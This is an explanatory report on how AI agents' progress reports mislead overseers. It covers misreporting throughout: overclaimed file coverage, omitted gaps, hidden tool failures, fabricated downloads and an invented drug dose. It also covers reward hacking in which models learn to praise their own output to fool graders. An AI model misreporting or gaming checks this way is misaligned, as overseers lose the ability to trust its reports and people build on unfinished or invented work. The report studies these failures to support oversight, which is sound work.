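# Relying on progress reports from AI agents, and how those reports can mislead

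## What an agent's progress report is and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. It can open files, run commands or fill in forms in a browser, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last one. A person might ask an agent to fix a fault in a program, review a few hundred documents or book a flight, and do something else while it works. When the agent stops, it writes up what it did. A progress report is any account an agent gives of its own work, at the end or along the way. The overseer is the person who assigned the work or is responsible for it, and who decides what to do based on the report.

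A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the request to the final report. The software around the model records the run in a transcript, which contains every message, every tool call (an instruction such as "open this file") and every result that a tool returned. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of things when the run ends. In the guide's example, an agent ends by saying "Your flight has been booked", and the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. The overseer has usually read only that sentence and hasn't checked the transcript or the database.

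*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that people tend to give agents short instructions that leave much open. The agent therefore decides which steps to take and also how to describe them in its progress report.

### Who acts on a report

The final summary is the most familiar kind of report. The overseer uses it to decide whether to accept the work, ask for more or look closer. An interim update helps the overseer decide whether to let the agent continue. If the task was to change a program, the agent may also write a description of the change. Its reader may be a colleague who never saw the original request but must decide whether to add the change to the shared code.

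Agents also report to other agents. When a job is too long for one session, the agent leaves notes for the next session, which starts without the earlier context. Anthropic describes such handovers in its work on coding runs that last several hours. The next agent builds on whatever the notes list as finished. An agent can also start a second agent, called a subagent, to do part of its task and report back. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a subagent in the company's coding agent as starting fresh, working on its own and returning only the relevant results to its parent. Anthropic explains in the product's documentation that the purpose is to keep search results and logs from filling up the main conversation. As a result, the parent doesn't see the evidence for the subagent's statements.

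When an agent delegates work to a subagent, it can report the subagent's tentative findings to the user as fact. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that delegated part of the diagnosis while repairing an audio player. The subagent suggested that one component might not be receiving sound. In its final report, the agent told the user as fact that the component carried no audio and that this caused the silence, though no observation in the transcript had isolated that cause. Anthropic has acknowledged in its documentation of Claude Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them" (quoted in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026).

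When an agent's run is longer than anyone is willing to watch, its report becomes the main source on what happened. An overseer could read the transcript instead, but transcripts can be long. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on a collection of 6,000 logged coding sessions that contains more than 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 per session. People also delegate long jobs so that they don't have to follow each step.

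### Three separate questions

A progress report raises three separate questions: whether the work is done, whether the report matches the transcript, and whether the agent left out something the reader needs. A favorable answer to one doesn't settle the others. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent can report an unfinished task accurately, or finish a task and describe it wrongly. Mittal and colleagues drew a similar distinction when they sorted Reddit complaints about AI agents. They counted a complaint about an agent that falsely claimed to have completed an action, but excluded one about an agent that had only failed to solve a coding problem.

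The table crosses the state of the work with what the agent reports about it.

| | The agent reports the work as done | The agent reports the work as not done |
|---|---|---|
| **The work is done** | The overseer accepts finished work, though details of the report may still be wrong. | The overseer repeats or throws away work that was fine. |
| **The work is not done** | The overseer accepts unfinished work and builds on it. | The overseer knows that something remains and can plan for it. |

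The case in the lower left cell does the most harm. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an agent had to update a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a set of changes into a shared program. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The agent had really done these steps, but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository, so the pull request was unchanged.

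Work in the upper left cell can also come with a false report. Another agent created four new to-do files, as it should have, but then told the user that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14, when the directory held 10. The error did the user little harm, because the files existed and only the count was wrong.

Real tasks often don't match any single row exactly. One agent reported that it had added a tooltip, the small explanatory text that appears over a button, in seven places in a program. For one of them, a chart button, it had added supporting code but no tooltip. Withdrawing the whole statement would have been as unhelpful as leaving it unchanged, because the user wouldn't have known about the progress elsewhere. In an accurate report, the agent would have listed the places that were ready and said that the chart button still had no tooltip.

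The table also has no column for work the report doesn't mention. An agent that leaves out an unfinished part hasn't reported it as done, but a reader who sees a confident summary with no caveat will probably assume that part is done.

### What makes a claim unfaithful

Yang and colleagues treat a report as a set of checkable claims. A claim is unfaithful if the transcript contradicts it or does not support it, whatever the agent intended. Contradiction is the simpler case, as when the agent reports a count of 14 but the directory listing shows ten.

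Lack of support takes more judgement to identify. One agent ran a program that checks code for errors, but filtered the output so that it saw only a line giving the number of files checked and the words "No fixes applied". It then told the user "All clean". The line showed that the check had run, but not whether it had found errors. A later check found a formatting error, but the claim was already unfaithful before anyone knew that. Yang and colleagues note that an unsupported claim is not necessarily false.

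Not every untested statement counts, either. One agent wrote that an installation command had created a certain file. The transcript showed that the file had been absent beforehand and that the command had succeeded, but nobody had looked for the file afterwards. The researchers still accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. Under their rule, a statement counts only if it asserts something identifiable that goes beyond what the agent's records establish.

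The unfaithful claims in the study fall into four groups. An agent may misreport an observation, as with the to-do count. It may credit a real result to the wrong thing, as when one agent announced that a new fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version. It may overstate what its work achieved, which is by far the most common of the four. Or it may give a faulty technical explanation, such as the cause one agent gave for the silent audio player.

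### A database repair that created no tables

Yang and colleagues give an example from SWE-chat, a collection of logged sessions between developers and coding agents. A developer's program was failing because it tried to read database tables that did not exist, so the developer asked an agent to repair the step that sets up the database. The agent added calls to a routine meant to create the tables and wrote, "This ensures tables exist before the checkpoint and shadow indexers try to query them."

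The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent went back to the routine and found the fault only when challenged. The routine processed its instructions, which were written in the database language SQL, in chunks. It discarded every chunk because each one began with a comment (a note for human readers), so no SQL statement reached the database.

Anyone scanning the transcript for signs of work would have found a real edit, but the tables were still missing, so the work was not done. The mistake in the report was the word "ensures". Adding a call to a routine does not show that the routine works, and the routine's code contradicted the claim. If the agent had written only that it had added the calls, the transcript would have supported that statement, and the developer would have had reason to treat the restart as a test.

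A report with softer wording can also mislead. In another session, an agent tested a plugin using a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin "should start normally" and would not hang. The user tried it at once and it hung. The word "should" left some room for doubt, but the agent was still claiming much more than it had tested. Tang and colleagues, who studied a much larger set of sessions, describe this as the usual form of inaccurate self-reporting, in which the agent reports partial or unverified work as complete. They identify errors through developers' objections in the chat, so their description covers only misreports that somebody noticed.

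### Overclaims, omissions and admissions

Three more terms describe how an agent deals with a gap in its work. An overclaim is an explicit statement that the agent did or verified more than the transcript shows. An omission is a gap that the report does not mention, without any explicit false claim. An admission is a plain statement that the agent did not do, or did not verify, part of the work.

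Smyth and colleagues built a set of tests, OverclaimBench, around this distinction. They gave agents collections of 100 to 519 files to review, asked them to state how they had scoped the review, and then used the tool calls to work out which files each agent had opened. The standard was lenient, because a file counted as opened if the agent had seen a single line that occurred in no other file.

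In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 had 240 mathematical proofs to vet. It opened one of them and overclaimed, reporting that it had read all 240 files in full. On the same task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 proofs line by line and checked only the headers of the rest, and it called 113 unread proofs "the main gap in what I'm telling you". Opus 5 missed one of the three faulty proofs that the researchers had planted, but a reader of its report knew that the vetting was incomplete and where most of the remaining work was.

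Omissions are harder to catch, because an agent can leave something out without writing anything false. GPT-5.6-terra, a model from OpenAI, had to judge whether a payments program of 221 files was ready for release. It reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" and listed the areas it had inspected. Every sentence in the report was true, but the report didn't mention that the agent had never opened 85 of the files. Compiling a file turns it into a form that a computer can run, and an agent can do this without reading the file. One of the unopened files contained a planted defect, which the agent missed.

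An overclaim can be hard to tell from an omission. Smyth and colleagues used an AI model to label the 774 incomplete reviews, then had it label each one eight times. It gave the same label every time for 705 of them. For 43 of the other 69, the labels differed on whether the agent had claimed full coverage or only failed to disclose the gap. Consistent labels can still be wrong, but the pattern is plausible. This distinction also matters least to the overseer, who in either case is left believing the agent did work that it didn't do.

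### Other kinds of false statement

Some of an agent's errors have little to do with its report on itself. If it gets the date of a treaty wrong, that is a factual error about the world, which a reader can check against outside sources. A reader can check an overclaim against the agent's own tool records, which, as Smyth and colleagues stress, were already available to the model when it wrote. The two kinds of error are harder to separate when the agent's task is to find out how something behaves. Yang and colleagues count a wrong technical explanation when the agent offers it as a finding about the problem at hand, but not when the agent is only explaining how a tool works in general.

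Sycophancy is echoing a view the user has expressed. It can lead to an unfaithful claim, for instance when a user remarks that a fix seems to work and the agent agrees without checking. Agents also make unfaithful claims without sycophancy, as they did in OverclaimBench, where the requests contained no view to echo.

Deliberate deception requires an intention to create a false belief. Researchers who study it typically give a model a goal to protect or a misdeed to hide, then watch whether it lies. The terms defined here don't require a finding of intent, because a transcript records which files an agent opened but seldom settles what the agent was trying to achieve. For example, two people can agree that an agent opened one proof out of 240 while disagreeing about whether a model can lie. An overseer who signs off the other 239 runs the same risk whichever of them is right.

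This definition of an overclaim includes both careless summaries and deliberate falsehoods, so the number of overclaims can't be read as the number of lies. The errors tend to make results look better than they are. Random mistakes would not explain this bias, but training can produce it without any intention to deceive.

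## How often agents' reports are wrong

Before reading a report, an overseer needs a rough idea of how often reports of that kind are wrong. Published figures range from under 2% to over 80%. Much of the spread comes from what each team counted, which might be a share of reports, sessions, complaints, or runs that had already fallen short. An overseer who applies the wrong figure may check far too little or far too much.

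### File reviews that should cover everything

The most tightly controlled figures come from OverclaimBench, for which Smyth and colleagues wrote five review tasks. Three concern code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of the files that configure a company's cloud infrastructure, and a decision on whether a payments program is ready for release. The other two concern text. In one, the agent checks 240 mathematical proofs, and in the other, it uses a software team's backlog of 519 documents to plan the team's next stretch of work. For each task, the agent must write a one-page brief.

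The researchers tested eight commercial models in their makers' own command-line software and four models with publicly available weights in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. Lack of room doesn't explain why the commercial agents skipped files, because even the largest set of files filled only 76% of the smallest limit on how much text a commercial model can take in at once.

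In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one required file unopened. Of those incomplete runs, it admitted the gap in 152, claimed full coverage in 409 (52.8%) and didn't mention the gap in 213 (27.5%). Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it contains an overclaim or an omission. By that definition, 80.4% of the incomplete runs and about 55% of all runs ended in a misleading report.

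Among incomplete runs, the rate of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Models also differed in how they misled. In all of its misleading reports, Opus 5 falsely claimed to have read everything. Grok-4.6 made that claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, but in 65.9% it didn't mention that it had left material unread. An overseer who looks only for false statements would miss most of Grok's misleading reports.

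These figures rest on a lenient rule that counted a file as opened if the agent or a subagent saw one distinctive line from it, even in keyword search results. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs. It had seen part of every file but only 57% of the lines, and the researchers still classed the run as complete. Among all the runs that touched every file, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines. A stricter rule would have classed some of these runs as incomplete and some of their reports as overclaims.

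The rule also doesn't count false statements about how carefully an agent read. In a separate check, the researchers gave a model one faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model certified the proof and said it had checked the argument line by line, but restated the faulty step in its correct form, as if the file had contained the standard argument.

### Faults that the reviews missed

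Each task contained between one and four planted defects, so Smyth and colleagues could also compare how many defects were missed in runs with accurate and misleading reports. Runs that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects. Runs with an omission missed 42.0%, and runs with an overclaim missed 58.2%, about 1.8 times the rate of the complete runs. In one overclaiming run, Claude Fable 5 reported reading all of the roughly 100 infrastructure files but had opened only 78. The only planted defect, a fraud alarm with its response switched off, was in one of the 22 files it had not opened.

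Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not.

Runs in which the agent admitted incomplete coverage missed the largest share of defects, 76.8%. Much of the difference is probably because admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were also harder to spot, so the figure doesn't show that candid agents do worse work. A reader who sees an admission also knows that defects may remain. Runs in which the agent truthfully claimed full coverage still missed 32.4%, so even a truthful claim leaves a good chance that the agent overlooked something.

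An overseer usually has a report that claims full coverage but doesn't know whether the claim is true. In OverclaimBench, agents made 409 false claims of full coverage and at most 366 true ones, because only 366 runs touched every file. A claim of full coverage on these tasks was therefore true at most 47% of the time.

Smyth and colleagues warn against applying their rates to all work by agents. They deliberately made the tasks demanding, with nested folders and defects spread across several files, because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behavior. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. The measured rates could also be lower than those in ordinary use, because models may report more honestly when they detect a test. In a further experiment, requiring agents to use subagents improved coverage,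 but when reviews were still incomplete, the reports were no more candid.

### Reports from ordinary coding sessions

For everyday programming, the best available estimate comes from Yang and colleagues. They drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat and took one report from each session that contained any. They excluded reports that did not describe work or that they could not classify, which left 435. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the transcript up to that point, and a second verified the labels.

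They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%). Of those reports, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. Since most of them had more than one, an overseer who finds an unfaithful claim has reason to look for others in the same report.

A report counted as wrong if it contained a single wrong claim, even one as harmless as a miscounted to-do list, so this figure is not the share of sessions in which the work failed. The true share of wrong reports in the sample may be somewhat higher, because the researchers could not settle every claim from the surviving records and kept reports with unsettled claims in the total.

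The researchers describe the result as a finding about the sampled reports, not an estimate for SWE-chat as a whole. SWE-chat covers only developers who work on public code and chose to publish their logs. If a developer abandoned a session's results, that session may have left no log, so some of the worst sessions are probably missing.

### What the errors are about

Yang and colleagues built their four categories from a separate set of cases. They began with complaints that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting and kept those in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. This left 339 disputed claims that they could classify.

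| Category | Share of the 339 claims | What the agent gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Overstated task success** | 69.3% | How much of the job is finished, or under what conditions the result works |
| **Misreported observations** | 13.3% | A number, an action or the result of a check |
| **Faulty technical explanations** | 12.4% | The cause of a problem, or how a tool behaves |
| **Misattributed evidence** | 8.3% | Which source, object or version a real result belongs to |

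The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category.

The most common of the three forms of overstated success is a claim that the work is complete when a required part is missing (32.4% of all the claims). One developer asked for a drop-down list of domains on a web page. The agent changed one form, confirmed that the program still built, and reported "All changes are in place". But the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes.

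In 20.9% of the claims, the agent promised behavior that failed under a condition the promise covered. One agent raised a service's default number of results from 100 to 20,000, then told the user to refresh the page to see every serious finding. The page always requested exactly 100 results, so the new default never took effect. In the remaining 16.5%, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked, as with the plugin that passed a test against a stand-in and then hung in the real program.

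As in the database repair, the agent had done real work in all three examples, and in two it had also run a check that passed. Its error was to claim more than this evidence supported.

Misattributed evidence is less common but can do just as much harm. One agent wrote a fix for a release process, uploaded it and told the developer that it was "already on that PR", meaning the pull request they were discussing. Somebody had merged that pull request more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix, so the merged program did not contain it.

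In 25 of the faulty explanations, agents presented an untested cause as established, and in 17 they stated a wrong rule about how something works. In one of those 17, the agent explained a missing message by saying that a tool does not print it during a dry run, a trial that changes nothing. The developer replied with dry-run output that contained the message.

These shares describe only errors that developers caught and agents admitted, so the proportions among all errors may differ. Developers test a claim of success when they try to use the result, but they can easily miss a wrong explanation or count. The true share of overstated success may therefore be lower than 69.3%.

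### Misreports that developers objected to

Tang and colleagues used developers' reactions to study the question. They combined SWE-chat with a larger set of exported chat histories to get 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. An AI model picked out episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected. A second pass discarded nearly half of them because the conversation did not support the model's account, which left 16,118. Two reviewers checked a sample of 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

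Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the episodes. It was the third most common problem, after breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%). An episode could have more than one label, and in 27.56% of the episodes with inaccurate self-reporting, the agent had also broken an instruction, typically by reporting that a condition the developer had set was met when it was not.

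The 22.58% figure is a share of complaints, not of all reports. It corresponds to roughly 3,640 episodes, or about 18 for every 100 sessions, although some sessions contain several. This count leaves out misreports that nobody noticed or that a developer fixed without comment, so it is closer to a minimum than to a typical rate.

The evidence that agents are becoming less honest about their work is weak. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of episodes that involved inaccurate self-reporting grew, but episodes of all kinds became less frequent relative to the number of developer messages, so the larger share doesn't show that misreports became more common. The mix of sessions also changed. Command-line agents, which tend to work more independently than agents inside a code editor, appear mostly in the later months, and inaccurate self-reporting makes up more of their episodes (26.66%,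 against 20.36% in editors). When Tang and colleagues analyzed the two kinds of session separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

An analysis of 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and other logs found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions, a much lower figure. An AI model judged whether the agent had given a materially false impression of success, and then whether the case was severe. To count as severe, a case had to have serious consequences, such as untested code going live after a false assurance, or involve blatant conduct, such as inventing test results. Doubtful cases counted as not severe. The figure therefore leaves out the many smaller inaccuracies that can still lead an overseer to accept unfinished work.

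### Tasks that the agent cannot complete

Some tasks fail for reasons outside the agent's control, such as a missing file or a broken tool. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such obstacles and recorded whether agents disclosed them. They tested eleven models from 2025 or earlier on 200 tasks across eight settings, including medicine, economics and law. The instructions did not encourage the agents to hide anything.

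Most agents hid the obstacle most of the time. When the file-reading tool was broken, agents gave an answer without reporting the failure in 62.5% of cases on average. GPT-4.1 did so least often (27.5%) and Kimi-k2 most often (97.5%). When the file opened but lacked the necessary information, the average was 76.4%.

In another set of tasks, the requested file was unreadable, but the same folder contained a readable file with a similar name. The agents used the substitute without saying so in 53.6% of cases. In one medical task, the agent's log contained the entry "Dose found: None" for Xarelto, a blood thinner. The agent then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

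The remaining tasks asked the agent to download a document and then do something else. When the agent had no download tool, it failed to mention the problem in 72% of cases, and in 22% it wrote its own document and passed it off as the download. When the requested document did not exist, the figures were 61% and 45%. Guo and colleagues counted a run as honest if the agent gave any hint that the content was synthetic, even inside the invented file.

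GPT-5 always disclosed the problem when the document did not exist, but it hid the failure in 62.5% of the tasks where the reading tool was broken. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model that honestly reports one kind of obstacle will also report another kind.

The wording of the request accounted for part of the problem. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed form, such as one option from a list, which made it hard to report a failure. When Guo and colleagues removed that requirement for three models with high rates of hidden failures, the rate fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one version of DeepSeek, from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5, and from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi-k2. Explicitly telling these models not to guess and to report problems also helped, but between 25% and 50% of failures were still hidden.

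Agents also fail at tasks that nobody has sabotaged. Laksh Advani's workshop paper *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies such cases, which Advani calls false success. According to Yang and colleagues, Advani compared agents' closing statements or status fields with automatic checks of the outcome. The tasks came from two existing benchmarks, tau2-bench for simulated customer service and AppWorld for simulated everyday apps. Yang and colleagues cite the work as evidence that claims of completion often don't match the actual outcome. They add that such a comparison tests only the claim that the task is done, so it misses other errors in the report.

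### Why the figures run from 2% to 80%

The highest figures come from cases where something had already gone wrong. The 80.4% from OverclaimBench covers only incomplete reviews, and Guo and colleagues made sure that no agent could do its task as requested. These figures measure how likely an agent is to hide a shortfall once there is one. They don't give the chance that the next report is misleading, which also depends on how often the agent falls short.

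How often agents' reports are wrong depends partly on how difficult the task is. An agent that has finished a job can truthfully report success. Smyth and colleagues suggest that agents are more likely to claim success without finishing when the work is long or tedious, because finishing then takes more effort but claiming to have finished does not. The reviews in their study were long enough that agents fell short about two times in three. Many everyday requests are smaller, so even the same model should give misleading reports less often on them.

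The 37.24% and 1.8% figures both come from SWE-chat. They differ mostly because Yang and colleagues counted any unfaithful claim, while the lower figure counts only the gravest cases. The methods differ too, since people labelled the reports in one analysis and an AI model judged whole sessions in the other. Even so, a twentyfold difference is plausible when the higher figure includes errors as minor as a miscounted list and the lower one is limited to problems like invented test results.

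Selection affects figures based on complaints, such as the one from Tang and colleagues. The Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues gathered for *Babysitting AI Agents* are even more selective, because they come from people annoyed enough to write in public. They confirm that users run into false claims of completion in daily life, but they can't yield a rate, because nobody knows how many uneventful runs went unreported.

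About 18 noticed misreports per 100 sessions is compatible with unfaithful claims in 37% of sampled reports if developers miss many errors or let them pass. The comparison is rough because the two samples partly overlap, and the first figure counts episodes while the second counts reports.

### Choosing a starting estimate

The table matches the main figures to the situations in which they are most useful.

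| Situation | Starting estimate | Source | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent had to review a large set of files in full | About 55% of reports mislead about coverage | Smyth and colleagues | The tasks were demanding by design |
| The agent reports on ordinary coding work | 37% of reports contain at least one unfaithful claim | Yang and colleagues | Some of the errors are minor |
| A file or tool that the agent needed was unavailable | 54% to 76% of reports hide the problem | Guo and colleagues | The models date from 2025 or earlier |
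| A developer has already complained about the agent | 23% of complaints involve a misreport | Tang and colleagues | Errors that nobody noticed are missing |

Suppose an overseer receives 20 coding reports a week, each from a separate session. Going by the SWE-chat sample, about seven will contain at least one unfaithful claim, most likely that more is finished or working than the transcript supports. At the 1.8% rate, a severe case would turn up about every three weeks, but the overseer couldn't tell from these rates which reports were unfaithful.

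It isn't safe to assume that newer models' reports are wrong less often. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench are newer than any that Guo and colleagues tested, and they misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The tasks are too different for this to show that reporting has got worse, but it is no evidence that the problem is fading.

Much less is known about agents' reports on work other than coding and file review. Two of the OverclaimBench tasks involve no code, and agents gave misleading reports on those too. In one run of the planning task, Grok-4.6 reported that it had read every ticket, activity history and linked record. It had opened 106 of the 519 documents and missed two planted problems, a leak of customer data and a backup that had been failing silently. The tasks by Guo and colleagues cover medicine, economics and law, but only situations in which the agent could not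 do what the user asked. None of these teams compared reports with transcripts for a sample of ordinary runs in which agents booked travel, handled correspondence or did office research.

An overseer can estimate the share of an agent's reports that falsely present a job as done by multiplying the agent's failure rate by the share of failures it hides. If an agent fails at one job in ten and hides 60% of its failures, 6 reports in 100 are false in this way. If it fails at half of its jobs and still hides 60% of its failures, 30 in 100 are false.

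The effect on reports of success is larger, because they exclude the failures the agent admits. If the agent reports every finished job as finished, 6 of its 96 success reports are false in the easy case, or about 6%, compared with 30 of 80 in the hard case, or 38%. An overseer who moves the agent from routine jobs to difficult ones should therefore trust its reports of success less, even if the agent hasn't changed and still admits the same share of its failures.

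## Why agents' reports lean toward good news

Agents' errors tend to flatter their own work, most likely because of how developers train them. An agent learns from scores, and whoever gives the scores can often see the report more easily than the work. A report that sounds successful can therefore score higher than an accurate one. The agent may keep reporting this way after training, when its overseer, too, can often see the report more easily than the work. Researchers have produced this effect in several experiments. The evidence that it explains commercial agents' reports is less direct, and ordinary error probably accounts for some of the problem.

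### How scores can reward a false report

Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to produce more of what scored well. The grader can be a person, a program or another AI model.

Suppose an agent has to review 100 files and write a brief, and the grader reads only the brief. In one attempt, the agent reads 60 files and says so. In a second, it reads 60 but claims to have read all 100. In a third, it reads all 100 and says so. The grader can't tell the second attempt from the third, so it gives both a high score and marks the first down as incomplete. Training then makes both high-scoring attempts more likely. Reading 60 files takes less effort than reading 100, so on long tasks the false brief may turn up more often than the true one and earn more of the reward. Over thousands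 of tasks, the agent gets better at writing briefs that look complete.

This process produces false reports if the grader misses some false claims and rewards a claim of completion more than an admission that the work is incomplete. Nobody has to want a false report, and the agent doesn't have to plan to deceive.

Checking the work solves only part of the problem. If a program runs hidden tests on the agent's code, a false report can't raise the score, but an honest one doesn't either, because such programs usually ignore the report. The greater danger is a grader that credits the accomplishments claimed in a report without examining the records. Yang and colleagues write that such a grader rewards the report rather than the work.

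### When a false claim pays

Suppose a grader gives 0.3 to an honest admission that part of the job is missing. It gives a false claim of completion 0 if it exposes the claim and 1 if it doesn't. If the grader exposes a share *q* of false claims, a false claim scores 1 − *q* on average, so lying scores higher than honesty unless the grader exposes at least 70% of false claims.

Penalizing exposed false claims reduces the share of them that the grader has to catch. If an exposed claim scores −1 and the grader exposes a fraction *q* of false claims, a false claim scores (1 − *q*) − *q*, or 1 − 2*q*, on average. When an admission scores 0.3, the grader then has to expose only 35% of false claims to remove the advantage of making them. In general, if an admission scores *a* and an exposed claim scores −*c*, a false claim scores higher on average than an admission as long as *q* is below (1 −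 *a*)/(1 + *c*). Raising the score for admissions also lowers this threshold. With no penalty and a score of 0.6 for an admission, it is 40%. But a higher score for admitting a gap also gives the agent less reason to close it.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a related trade-off on small language models. In one task, a model had to judge whether a short Python function was correct. If it answered "buggy", it had to supply an input on which the function failed, which a program then checked. The answer "correct" always earned a fixed reward without any check, so a model could bluff by calling a buggy function correct and still get the reward.

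The honest answer earns more reward on average than the bluff when *pr* is greater than *b*, where *p* is the chance that the model's input exposes the bug, *r* is the reward for a confirmed bug, and *b* is the reward for the bluff. Before training, one of the models supplied a working input in 73.5% of its attempts. At that rate, equal rewards would have favored the bluff, and honesty would have earned more only if the reward for a confirmed bug was more than about 1.36 times the reward for the bluff.

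The experiments largely matched this rule. Across seven combinations of models and tasks, when *pr* exceeded *b* at the start, no run ended with the model mostly bluffing. Below that threshold, most runs collapsed, meaning the model gave the honest answer in at most 20% of the cases that called for it. Some runs just below the threshold did not collapse, because the model got better at the honest task before bluffing could take over. To test that explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the check with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, at the model's original success rate. Getting better at the task then no longer increased the reward, and every run below the threshold collapsed.

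Rewarding the honest answer far too much also backfired. When *pr* was three times *b*, two models trained on code judged only 45% and 52% of correct programs to be correct. These models were small and gave verdicts rather than reports, so the exact thresholds won't carry over to commercial agents. But the experiments show that a reward can turn a mostly honest model into one that bluffs, and that the balance between two payoffs largely predicts when this happens.

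### What a grader with a partial view teaches

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out the general case mathematically. They analyzed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of attempts and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Lang and colleagues assumed that the person sees only part of what happened, such as a log, and forms a belief about the rest, whereas earlier analyses assumed that the person could see everything.

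Each run has a real value, which depends on everything that happened, and an apparent value, which is the average value the person would expect from the observations alone. With enough comparisons, standard RLHF learns the apparent value and trains the agent to maximize it. The difference between the two values is called the overestimation error when a run looks better than it is, and the underestimation error when it looks worse.

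Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of bad behavior, both relative to some reference agent:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the agent has a higher average overestimation error than the reference agent, and its runs also have a higher average apparent value.
- **Overjustification:** the agent has a lower average underestimation error, but its runs have a lower average real value. The researchers compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

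Their main theorem compares an agent that scores as high as possible on apparent value with one that scores as high as possible on real value, when neither does both. If a given run always produces the same observations, the first agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second.

For any agent, average apparent value minus average real value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The first agent looks better than the second but does worse, so this difference is larger for the first agent. It must therefore be overestimated more or underestimated less than the second. More overestimation combined with a better appearance is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation combined with worse results is called overjustification.

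In one example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and a toolkit called CUDA, and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can skip CUDA, try to install it normally, or try to install it with a command that suppresses error messages. If the installation succeeds, the log looks the same either way. If it fails, a normal attempt leaves an error in the log, while a suppressed attempt leaves nothing. An evaluator who sees no mention of CUDA has to guess whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure.

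What the agent learns depends on how likely the evaluator thinks it is that a silent log hides a failure. As an invented example, suppose the evaluator values a skipped installation at 0, a visible failure at −4 and a hidden failure at −10. If the evaluator thinks a silent log has a 20% chance of hiding a failure, it values the log at −2. That is better than the −4 for a visible failure, so training favors hiding errors until the evaluator puts the chance above 40%. Lang and colleagues calculated the equivalent threshold for their own version of the example, and their simulated agents changed behavior exactly where they had predicted.

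The problem also disappears if the evaluator knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly from that knowledge, because apparent and real value are then equal on average, but evaluators rarely know an agent that well.

Lang and colleagues assume that what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, not on what the agent says about it. They mention AI systems that describe their own results, such as one that assures its client that an investment is growing, but leave them out of the analysis. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to written progress reports. But an agent that writes the evaluator's evidence has more control over it than one that can only suppress error messages, so the incentive is unlikely to be weaker.

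### Models that learned to praise their own work

Developers have seen models learn to claim success during training. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model whose answers a second model graded against a list of criteria. As training went on, the first model increasingly claimed that its answers met the criteria, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the question asked for. The grader could give these answers high scores, so the researchers had another model regrade the suspicious ones, with instructions to quote the text that met each criterion. They removed the credit when the quoted text was missing or was only a heading.

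*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that simulates the environment agents work in. When an agent issues a command, the simulator predicts what the tool would return. During training, another model rated these predictions for qualities such as accuracy and realism. The simulator learned to insert assurances such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the rating instructions. Its scores rose even though its predictions did not improve. An agent working in such a simulator could receive false confirmation that its commands had worked.

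The developers reduced the problem partly by basing a tenth of the reward on automated correctness checks, which praise can't influence. They also told the rating model to require an exact match wherever only one output could be right.

Yang and colleagues cite an earlier assistant, SALMON, that added notes to its answers calling them helpful or perfect. They also cite a contrary result from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares chatbots' answers, in which a fixed persuasive response with no information about the task won less than 1% of its comparisons. Empty praise doesn't fool every grader, which may be one reason unfaithful reports so often contain real work, since a claim of success is more convincing next to an actual edit or a passing test.

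### An early test with human evaluators

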